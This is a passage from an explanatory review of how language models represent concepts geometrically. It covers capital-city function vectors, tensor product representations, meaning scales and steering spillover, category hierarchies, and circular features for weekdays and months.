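| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% | about 22% |

The vectors often raised the correct word without making it the top prediction. The correct word's average rank improved from about 10th to 3rd for world capitals and from about 17th to 4th for US state capitals. For most countries, the vector didn't bring the capital to the top, so China and Beijing are an unusually clear example. The past-tense vector helped irregular verbs about as much as regular ones, so it wasn't just adding "-ed".

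Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium had only weak associations between less frequently mentioned countries and their capitals. The model sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Words that the model splits into several tokens caused further errors. Replacing only one layer's output raised the correct word's rank among the model's predictions, but not to the top, which suggests that the model normally makes the change over several layers.

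The vector also helped on a more natural prompt, a request for a capital with no example before it. Replacing the later feed-forward outputs with the vector raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%. Part of this gain came from the format of the answer, because the unmodified model tended to start a full sentence instead of naming the city immediately.

In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, the same procedure worked well for capitalisation but had only a very weak effect on world capitals. GPT-J may compute capitals in another way, or the researchers may not have chosen the best layers. They saw the switch from country to capital in models of up to 176 billion parameters, but they tested the transfer of vectors only in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J.

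### How one vector can give many capitals

At first it may seem odd that adding the same vector can produce Beijing for China and Paris for France. The model's final step scores each word by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a vector e for that word. Let x be the residual stream when it represents a country, and o the added vector. If we ignore rescaling and whatever the remaining attention layers do, Beijing's lead over Paris is

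(e_Beijing − e_Paris) · (x + o) = (e_Beijing − e_Paris) · x + (e_Beijing − e_Paris) · o

The last term is the same for every country, so the added vector can't explain why the model picks Beijing for China and Paris for France. It can raise the scores of capitals as a group above those of countries, but the choice between capitals has to come from x. The states for China and France must already differ in a way that lines up with the difference between the vectors for Beijing and Paris.

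A vector that works across the family is therefore evidence that the model's processing uses the family's arrangement. A list of separate facts would need a different update for each country, whereas here one update works for many, as long as the countries are laid out to match their capitals. If we swapped the states for China and France, each state would still stand for exactly one country, but adding the vector would give the wrong capitals. The firing-rate adder failed in the same way when its code was scrambled.

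Attention could also explain the result, because the experiment replaced the feed-forward layers but left attention running. The added vector might cause a later attention head to retrieve the capital from the token "China". The vector would then only trigger the retrieval, and the arrangement of the countries would matter less. Merullo and colleagues cite other work from 2023 that found a different mechanism for recalling facts, and they say it is unclear how the two mechanisms interact. Switching off those attention heads, or disturbing the arrangement of the countries, would help to decide between the explanations.

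Neither explanation requires the model to compute the offset between two words. No known component takes in "Poland" and "Warsaw" and subtracts one from the other. The feed-forward layer produces the vector from its weights and the current state, much as a person can add three to a number without first working out 10 − 7. On Shea's account, the vector has its own content, roughly "capital of", which differs from a relation between two vehicles representing something. The result therefore supports an organised family but doesn't establish a map.

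The model doesn't use this method for every relation. In the capital task, the country's name rose to the top of GPT-2 Medium's predictions before the answer did. This didn't happen when the model named a country's official language, although it was correct 71% of the time. It also didn't happen for people's nationalities or animals' categories. In all three of these relations, several items can share an answer. Each noun has its own plural, but the results for plurals were also mostly negative, so a one-to-one relation doesn't guarantee that the model will use this method. These tests looked only for the sequence of predictions and didn't try to transfer a vector.

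The model also uses a different mechanism when the answer is already in the prompt. If the text has just said that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, attention can copy the word "Warsaw". In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by 73% on a task that required changing a word from the prompt, but by only 17% when the model could copy the word unchanged.

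### Offsets that depend on the word

Work from 2026 suggests that a constant offset is a special case. In many situations, the added vector depends on the word, though it may still follow a rule.

McCoy and colleagues studied how networks represent which word is in which position. A plain sum of word vectors can't do this, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. They proposed that networks use something close to a tensor product representation, an idea from cognitive science. Each item has a vector f and each position has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The network's vector for the whole structure is then approximately

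W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

Parallelograms follow from this formula. For lists of letters, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS equals the vector for VMZ, because subtracting QS and adding VS only replaces Q with V in first place. This offset is the same whatever other letters are in the list.

Moving a word to a new position is different, because no single vector does it for every word. To change an adjective from describing the object to describing the subject, we have to add W(f ⊗ (r_subject − r_object)), where f is the adjective's vector. Suppose that "polite" is (2, 1), "clever" is (1, 3), the object position is (1, 0) and the subject position is (0, 1), and leave out W. The vector that moves "polite" is (−2, 2, −1, 1), and the one that moves "clever" is (−1, 1, −3, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.71,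 the same as that of the two words. The same formula gives the right vector for every adjective, and similar adjectives get similar vectors.

McCoy and colleagues tested the proposal on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They fitted the formula to the model's activations, then edited them by subtracting the vector for one pairing of item and position and adding the vector for another. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

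Some of these edits are less impressive than they sound, because changing which word is present usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's own token. Moving a word to a new position worked much less well that way and depended on changing the representations of other tokens too. To test whether the fitted vectors were just a long list, the researchers left some pairings out of the fitting data. The formula still predicted those pairings well above a strong chance level in every task except arithmetic. This is good evidence of a systematic rule, although the researchers had to specify the items and positions in advance.

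The other two studies from 2026 measured how vectors are arranged but did not test whether the models use that arrangement. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context changes a word's vector. They gave models about 1,000 words, first in a neutral phrase ("Thinking of the following concept") and then in phrases that drew attention to, for example, the word's sensory properties. If a context only added a constant vector, every word's vector would move by the same amount in the same direction.

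The words moved by different amounts in different directions. The direction that explained the most variation accounted for only 7 to 15% of it. This doesn't rule out a common shift, since variation is usually measured around the average, which removes any shift the words share. Hu and colleagues' other measure implies that a word's movement was typically about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees away. So a context seems to move words in a broadly shared direction, but a large part of each movement is specific to the word. Hu and colleagues describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure.

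The part specific to each word was partly systematic. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, although these correlations were modest. Similarities between movements in one model also predicted how unseen words would move in three others, clearly better than shuffled similarities did. The study compares one word in two contexts, so it bears only indirectly on relations between two words.

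In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) matched 18 words and phrases for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees. They computed a steering vector for each one from a difference of averages, as researchers do for refusal. If relations were constant offsets, the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" should be parallel to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C.

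In the model Gemma 2 2B, matching steps were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. Even among the temperatures, the steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, so there wasn't a single direction for "warmer". But the two sets of steps were arranged similarly. If two steps between water words were close in direction, the matching steps between temperatures tended to be close too. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Similarly, turning a drawing by 90 degrees puts each line at right angles to its original but keeps the angles between the lines the same.

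Cowley and colleagues found similar matches for common metaphors, such as argument as war, and the main results held in two larger models. But only two of ten comparisons between professions, such as matching doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, did better than shuffled labels. Many of the Celsius vectors were also poor at making the model write about the intended temperature. The researchers suspect that matching arrangements let a model compare distant subjects through a simple mapping, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown any model doing this.

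## Scales of meaning and nested categories

If similar feature directions represent similar properties, the angle between two directions should reflect how closely people associate the two properties. Psychologists have measured these associations since the 1950s with the semantic differential, a survey that asks people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard or kind to cruel. The scales overlap a great deal, with people tending to rate soft words as kind and strong words as big. Charles Osgood and others found that three dimensions capture most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

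### Do the angles match people's judgements?

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared such ratings with the token embeddings of language models. The ratings came from a recent survey of 1,750 people in the US, with about 24 rating each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues computed a good–bad direction by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". A word's position on the scale was the cosine similarity between its vector and this direction.

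Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, did the same in a middle layer. They averaged each word's activations over four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Token embeddings | Activations in a middle layer |
| Main models | Gemma 3 (1B, 12B and 27B) | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
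| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation between words' positions and human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale | Above 0.3 on every scale, above 0.8 on the best |
| Variation in words' positions that three dimensions explain | 40% to 55% | Over 70% |

These correlations concern one direction at a time. Two scales could correlate across words even if their directions were at right angles. On a graph of people's heights and weights, for example, the axes are at right angles, but height and weight still correlate because the points lie along a diagonal. Both studies therefore also measured the angles between the scale directions.

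In the embeddings of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of scales had a cosine similarity below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of more than 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 or less. The cosine similarities between scales also matched people's judgements, with a correlation of 0.76 between the cosine similarity of two scales and their correlation in the survey. Crowding could make some angles small, but it wouldn't produce this match. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a close match in the middle layers too.

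In the second study, the top three dimensions explained over 45% of the variation among the 32 scale directions in the smaller Llama model and over 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been at right angles to each other, any three dimensions would have explained about 9%. The first dimension was evaluation, as in the survey, but the later dimensions matched the survey less closely. In the Gemma embeddings, for example, the second dimension was closer to vibrancy (blank or colourful, bland or savoury) than to potency.

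Some of the similarity could come from how the researchers built the directions. "Kind" and "beautiful" are both words of praise, so subtracting "cruel" from one and "ugly" from the other may leave some goodness in both differences. Suppose a model has separate, mutually perpendicular directions for goodness, kindness and beauty, and each scale direction contains 0.6 of goodness and 0.8 of its own property. The two scales then have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This similarity would reflect the goodness they really share, but the network's own features would be the three perpendicular directions, much as in Smith's example of red circles and red squares sharing a direction for red.

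### Steering one scale and measuring another

Both studies then tested whether these angles affect what the model does. They asked the model whether it associated a word, say "piano", more with "soft" or "hard", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They repeated the question after moving the vector for "piano" towards "beautiful". If "soft" became more probable relative to "hard", steering along one scale had also affected another.

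Suppose that the vector for "piano" has length 10, and that the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Kozlowski and Boutyline added a vector 0.33 times as long as the word's own, which here means moving 3.3 units towards "beautiful". The word's projection onto the soft–hard direction then rises by

3.3 × 0.3 = 0.99

Suppose also that each unit of projection raises the log-odds of "soft" by 0.4. If the probability of "soft" was 50% before the push, it rises to about 60%. For a scale with a cosine similarity of only 0.05, the same push would raise it to 51.6%.

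The more closely two scales aligned, the more steering one of them changed the ratings on the other. This spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model and was smaller in the larger Gemma models. It was also much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one. However, the effect on the scale the researchers meant to steer was also weaker in the larger Llama model, by roughly a factor of ten, so Kozlowski and Boutyline think that model resists steering in general. In one small Qwen model, many pairs appeared to have almost no spillover because the model was already nearly certain of its answers. In the example above, the push that adds 10 points at 50% would add only 0.3 points at 99%. The cluster of pairs with near-zero spillover disappeared when the researchers measured log-odds instead of probabilities.

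This is better evidence than the match with the survey, because changing the vectors changed the answers. Pairs of scales at nearly right angles act as a control, since a push of the same size along one scale had little effect on ratings on the other. In the second study, the researchers changed only the vectors at the tokens of the word being rated, and not at the final token, where the model chooses its answer. The push therefore couldn't directly make the word "soft" more likely. Later layers had to use the altered vector for "piano" to produce a different rating.

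However, spillover doesn't show that the model benefits from the angle. If the two directions were close together only because of crowding, the projection would still rise by 0.99, and the spillover would be interference.

Both papers argue that the overlap is useful, citing a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart that overlapping representations generalise automatically. If a model has little information about something except that it is beautiful, predicting that it is soft will be right more often than not. But the overlap also makes it harder to change one property alone, and it leads to the wrong prediction for a diamond, which is beautiful and hard. I think the overlap probably does help, since the angles match human ratings, but neither study changed the angles to check whether the model's judgements got worse, as Artiga's test would require.

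### Which angles count?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training doesn't determine the angle between two directions, which I have so far treated as a fact about the network. A language model's final step uses only the dot products of a context vector x with each word's vector e. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every e with Ae and every x with A⁻ᵀx, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, leaves these dot products unchanged.

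For example, take two differences between word vectors, (1, 0) for male to female and (0, 1) for English to French, and a context vector (3, 2). The dot products are 3 and 2. Let A keep (1, 0) fixed and turn (0, 1) into (1, 1). The context vector becomes (3, −1), and its dot products with the two differences are still 3 and 2. The predictions haven't changed, but the angle between the differences has gone from 90 degrees to 45.

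The final step never compares two word vectors, so it doesn't depend on the angle between them. To measure that angle, researchers must choose an inner product, such as the ordinary dot product or one of many alternatives. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and it defines lengths and angles.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that puts two concepts at right angles whenever they can vary freely. Language and gender can, because all four of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" exist. English to French and English to Russian can't, because a word can't make both changes at once. Calculating this from a long list of concepts would be impractical, so they use a shortcut. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Given this assumption, a suitable inner product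 of two directions u and v is

uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how they vary in each direction and how those variations go together. This is equivalent to whitening, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction, and then using the ordinary dot product. The assumption leaves other inner products open, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for picking this one among them.

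They tested it on 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with seven billion parameters. Most concepts were nearly at right angles to each other, but those within groups such as the verb concepts and the language pairs were not. Some of the remaining similarity has nothing to do with meaning. For example, the changes from French to German and from French to Spanish share a starting point, so they would be 60 degrees apart even if the vectors for the three languages were at right angles and equally long.

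The inner product can also be used for steering. Adding C⁻¹u to the context vector changes concept u. It also changes any other concept v by vᵀC⁻¹u, the inner product of the two concepts, so v stays the same if the two are orthogonal under this inner product. In the experiment, steering from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative likelihood of "king" and "King".

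Kozlowski and colleagues object that whitening removes overlaps that carry meaning. When they whitened the embeddings before measuring words' positions on the scales, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. This supports their view that the original angles contain information about how people judge words. But the whitening changed only the researchers' measurements, so the drop isn't evidence that the model relies on those angles.

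The choice of inner product matters to the linear representation hypothesis too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Angles can be part of what a network represents if we treat two representations as the same only when a rotation turns one into the other, but not if we allow any matrix.

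### Animal, bird and fish

The scales all have two ends, but many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the earlier approach to such concepts. They give each category a vector whose inner product with a word's vector should be the same fixed number for every member of the category and zero for every other word. They estimated these vectors in the model Gemma for 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into nested categories.

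They argue that a set of alternatives such as bird, fish and mammal forms a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners. Two alternatives give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. This follows if the model can assign any probabilities to the alternatives. If "mammal" lay exactly midway between "bird" and "fish", its score would always be the average of theirs, and the model could never rate "mammal" as more likely than both.

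For nested categories, they argue that the parent's vector is at right angles to the step from parent to child. Suppose that, after whitening, the vectors are

animal = (2, 0), bird = (2, 1), fish = (2, −1)

The step from animal to bird is (0, 1). Its dot product with "animal" is 0, so the two are at right angles. The step from fish to bird, (0, 2), is also at right angles to "animal". The first number represents whether something is an animal, and the second represents which kind. If a researcher steers the model from fish to bird, the reading for "animal" stays at 4, as it should, because a bird is as much an animal as a fish is.

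The evidence for this proposal is weak. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, repeats the analysis with made-up categories, including one that contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These random categories produced the same simplices and right angles as the animal categories. Real animal categories also produced them in an untrained model with random word vectors. The directions for joy and sadness were close to a right angle apart, though we'd expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

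The critics argue that if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could put every word at right angles to every other, whatever the words meant. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, but random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are still nearly at right angles. A few random points in such a space also almost always form a simplex, because one of them almost never falls on the line or plane through the others.

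The method of estimation adds to the problem, because it gives roughly a rescaled average of the vectors of a category's members. If b and f are two vectors of the same length and their parent is their average, then

½(b + f) · (b − f) = ½(‖b‖² − ‖f‖²) = 0

The parent category's direction is perpendicular to the difference between its children's directions, whatever the angle between the children's directions. This holds for a toaster and a penguin as well as for a bird and a fish.

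Comparing true parents with shuffled ones doesn't avoid this problem. If we sort four unrelated words, all at right angles to each other, into two made-up categories, the cosine similarity between a category's vector and the step from that category to a word is 0 when the word belongs to the category and −0.58 when it doesn't. True parents differ from shuffled ones here only because a category's average includes its own members.

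### A tree that comes from word counts

The critique undermines the evidence from right angles, but it doesn't show that language models fail to reflect hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a different account in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, starting from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. In their example, "tree" and "plant" occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

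Word2vec's vectors depend on such counts. In an idealised version, the dot product of two words' vectors depends on how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Nava and Wyart found that this quantity falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the tree. For organisms, their fit gives a cosine similarity of

e^(−1.235 d)

for two words d steps apart. A parent and child, such as "animal" and "bird", are one step apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.29. Siblings such as "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, at 0.08. For "bird" and "flower", four steps apart, it is 0.007. So relatedness appears as a smaller angle, although most of the angles are still large.

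From this, Nava and Wyart prove that the main dimensions of the vectors split the tree from coarse to fine. The words bird, fish, flower and tree illustrate why. Let s be the similarity of siblings and t the similarity of words on different branches. The variance is proportional to 1 + s − 2t along the dimension that separates animals from plants, and to 1 − s along the one that separates bird from fish. The first is larger whenever s is larger than t. With the fitted values, 1 + s − 2t is about 1.07 and 1 − s is about 0.92.

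They tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet, using word2vec vectors and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score output words. In both cases, the main dimensions matched the prediction clearly better than with shuffled words. The Gemma result held with and without whitening, so the critics' main objection does not apply to it. Their formula also reproduces the nearly 90-degree angles between a parent and the step to its child, without assuming that the model uses them.

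Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry needn't reflect a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Related work uses the same approach to explain why the months form a circle. The theory covers word2vec and leaves out words with several meanings, and nobody has extended it to how transformers learn. It also explains only where the arrangement comes from, not whether a model uses it. A model could learn a tree from word counts and then rely on it, so testing for that still requires interventions.

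### Changing a word's parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues carried out such interventions in four Llama and Qwen models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Unlike Park and colleagues, they worked in the layers between input and output and included names made up of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

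They first approximated the model's step from a child to its parent, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan", by a matrix and a constant vector. Running this map backwards from "Japan" gave a direction that marks a place as part of Japan. They fitted the maps on some branches of a tree and tested them on others, such as fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. In the Llama model with eight billion parameters, picking the direction that best matched a word's vector gave the right parent from 52% of the time for research topics to 93% for organisations.

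The researchers tried to change a word's parent category by subtracting the direction for the old parent and adding the direction for the new one. They counted an edit as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The method got the model to place Silvassa, a city in India, in Japan, but failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player. Success rates in the same model ranged from 35% for research topics to 67% for places. Directions made by averaging a parent's children did much worse, at 5% to 42%. Edits were less successful in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, which may not represent this information linearly.

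A single map that works on branches it was not fitted on is good evidence for the kind of systematic rule that Shea requires of an organised family. However, the information occupied about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions, and these dimensions differed between subjects. A map fitted on one subject could often identify parents in another, but it was much worse at changing them, and for some pairs of subjects the edits almost never worked. The dimensions the model uses may therefore differ from those that let a researcher identify the parent.

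Sakata and colleagues also compared the overall shapes of the hierarchies, using a method that doesn't require matching individual items. The average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. The right angle in Park and colleagues' account implies that moving Silvassa from India to Japan should leave it in Asia, but the edits tested only whether one parent overtook another.

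### Small angles and right angles

In the studies of scales, the directions for related properties are separated by small angles. In Park and colleagues' account of categories, the vector for a parent category is at right angles to the step from it to its child, even though concepts such as animal and bird are closely related. Part of this conflict disappears when we consider which vectors are being compared. In the example with three categories, "animal" and "bird" are 27 degrees apart and "bird" and "fish" are 53 degrees apart, because all three vectors contain the same animal part. Subtracting one vector from another removes that part and leaves a vector at right angles to it. A 2025 presentation of the work by Choe, Veitch and colleagues reports both patterns in Gemma. Cosine similarities between whole category vectors follow distance in WordNet, while the steps down the tree are nearly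 at right angles.

The rest of the conflict comes from two meanings of "related". Beauty and softness often go together, which is why people's ratings of them correlate. But a thing can have one without the other, since a diamond is beautiful and hard, and mud is soft and ugly. The 2023 paper's standard implies that two properties that can vary this freely should have directions at right angles. Park and colleagues base that standard on words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, and note that such properties may well correlate in ordinary text.

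A model that predicts text needs information about which attributes tend to occur together and which can vary separately. It should predict that an unfamiliar beautiful thing is soft, but drop that prediction when the text contradicts it. The ordinary dot product preserves more of the information about co-occurrence, and whitening is designed to bring out the information about separate variation. "Beautiful" and "soft" can therefore be at a right angle after whitening and at a smaller angle before it, and neither angle alone shows whether the model treats the two as related.

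## Days and months arranged in a circle

Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle. If a network stored the day of the week as a position along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be the furthest apart even though they are neighbours. Placing the days on a circle keeps them next to each other, but requires two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched language models for such features and found circles for both weekdays and months (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

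### When two dimensions make one feature

A circle lies in a plane, so we could describe it with two ordinary feature directions, one for each axis. To distinguish real two-dimensional features from pairs of separate directions, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Otherwise, they call it irreducible. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, since knowing how far north a place is doesn't help us guess how far east it is. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example of parts that don't occur together.

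Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 meet this definition. Their coordinates aren't independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and must be 1 or −1 when the first is 0. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a circle looks the same from every angle. The feature also isn't a mixture of simpler ones, because no straight line contains a sizeable share of the points, as one would in a mixture.

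Seven exact points would less easily meet the strict definition of an irreducible feature, because a line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of the points. We could treat those two days as a one-dimensional feature and the other five as something else. Real activations scatter around the corners, and Engels and colleagues replace the strict definition with two scores. The first is the minimum mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. By these scores, a weekday circle is irreducible only to a degree, and it would be more clearly irreducible if the model also used the space between the days.

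To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary directions are enough to span a plane, but reconstructing most points on a circle would then require both at once, which the autoencoder's sparsity penalty discourages. The penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns many directions that point to different parts of the circle. Neighbouring directions will have a high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes.

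Engels and colleagues found the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles in GPT-2. They also found the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B. They spotted the GPT-2 circles by eye, but the circles also ranked high by score among 1,000 groups, with the weekdays 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, the directions of second and third greatest variation. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

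### Does the model read the circle?

These plots show that the circles exist. To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting day or month and every interval up to a full week or year.

| | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
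| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but does no better than guessing at the arithmetic, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them. The other two models can do much of the arithmetic, but both fail when the same problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

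For these two models, Engels and colleagues edited the activation vector at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced the vectors to their top five principal components and fitted a probe that places the days at equal angles on a circle. Then they moved the vector's position on the circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. After this edit, later layers could get the starting day only from the position on the circle. They measured how far the model's scores shifted from the old answer to the new one in 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits.

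In the early layers, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the token's whole activation vector with one from a question about the new day. It usually had a larger effect than copying in only the top five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle edit because it removed traces of the original day from the rest of the vector by averaging. The five-component edit left the rest of the vector unchanged, so those traces might have remained. All these edits stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, because by then the models had copied the day to the final token.

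The circle from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the probe's, even though Engels and colleagues hadn't used the arithmetic questions to find its plane. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's output score was on average 2.58 higher than the old answer's with the probe's circle, and 2.01 higher with the autoencoder's. At layer 6, the new answer's score was still 2.32 higher with the same autoencoder circle, while the layer-8 probe had no effect.

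The edits show that two coordinates are enough to specify the day and that later layers use them, but not that the order of the days around the circle matters. Each edit moved the vector to a position that already represented one of the days, so a network that looked up a response for each of seven positions would have given the same results. Engels and colleagues also tried positions all over the plane in layer 5 of Mistral and found that the answer depended on the angle, but a network that matched each vector to the nearest of seven angles would behave the same way. Artiga's test of disturbing the arrangement would distinguish a lookup table from a computation that uses the order, but Engels and colleagues didn't try it.

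### Four seasons at the corners of a square

Calendar arithmetic isn't the only possible reason for a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur near each other, as Nava and Wyart do for trees of categories. Their theory starts with the same comparison with chance, in a table where each pair of words has a score of approximately

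log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur together and P(i) is how often word i occurs at all. A score of 0 means chance.

Karkada and others showed earlier that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every value by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of the word vectors.

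Suppose the score of two seasons depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for opposites.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Multiplying it by the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2 in every row, so this pattern has eigenvalue 2. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) come out unchanged, so both have eigenvalue 1. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 0 in every row, so it has eigenvalue 0.

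The constant pattern is the same for every season, so it drops out when we subtract the average. The alternating pattern contributes nothing. That leaves the pair with eigenvalue 1. After we scale each pattern to length 1, the seasons are at

winter (0.71, 0), spring (0, 0.71), summer (−0.71, 0), autumn (0, −0.71)

These are the corners of a square, in calendar order. The diagonals are equally long because the two eigenvalues are equal.

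The two patterns are a cosine and a sine, measured at four points. The same happens for any number of equally spaced points. Take a sine wave over the months and let x be a month's position in the year. Multiplying by the table adds up the wave's values at all the months, weighted by their scores with the month at x. Months at the same distance d on either side have the same weight, and

sin(x + d) + sin(x − d) = 2 cos(d) sin(x)

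so each such pair adds a multiple of the wave's own value at x. The total is the same wave with a different height, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Waves with one cycle a year give a circle, and waves with two or more cycles a year bend it into further dimensions.

In Wikipedia, the scores between months do depend mainly on the interval, and they fall off roughly exponentially as it grows. For an exponential fall, Karkada and colleagues show that the size of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

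1 / √(1 + (πnσ)²)

where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which the score falls to about 37%. With σ = 1, the two-cycle wave is about half the size of the one-cycle wave and the three-cycle wave about a third. The two strongest components therefore show a circle, and adding the next one bends it into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle.

In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the months form the predicted circle, although "May" had to be left out when choosing the plane because it is also a verb. When Gemma 2 2B is given the phrase "The month of the year is" followed by each month, its activation vectors form a similar circle, and the similarities between them match the predicted pattern. With this context, "May" moves towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain.

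### Removing the evidence about pairs of months

To test whether the circle comes from how often months occur together, Karkada and colleagues deleted that information from the table of scores. They set every entry for a pair of months to chance, which changed 144 of 625 million entries, and left the months' scores with all other words as they were. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table, not the text. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order, and the similarities between the new vectors closely matched the deleted scores.

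Their explanation is that the time of year is a hidden variable that affects many words besides the months. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word i has a peak time tᵢ and that its frequency at time t is

P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at the peak and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives a score for each pair that depends only on the distance between their peaks. The symmetry that the seasons example assumed now follows from the influence of the season.

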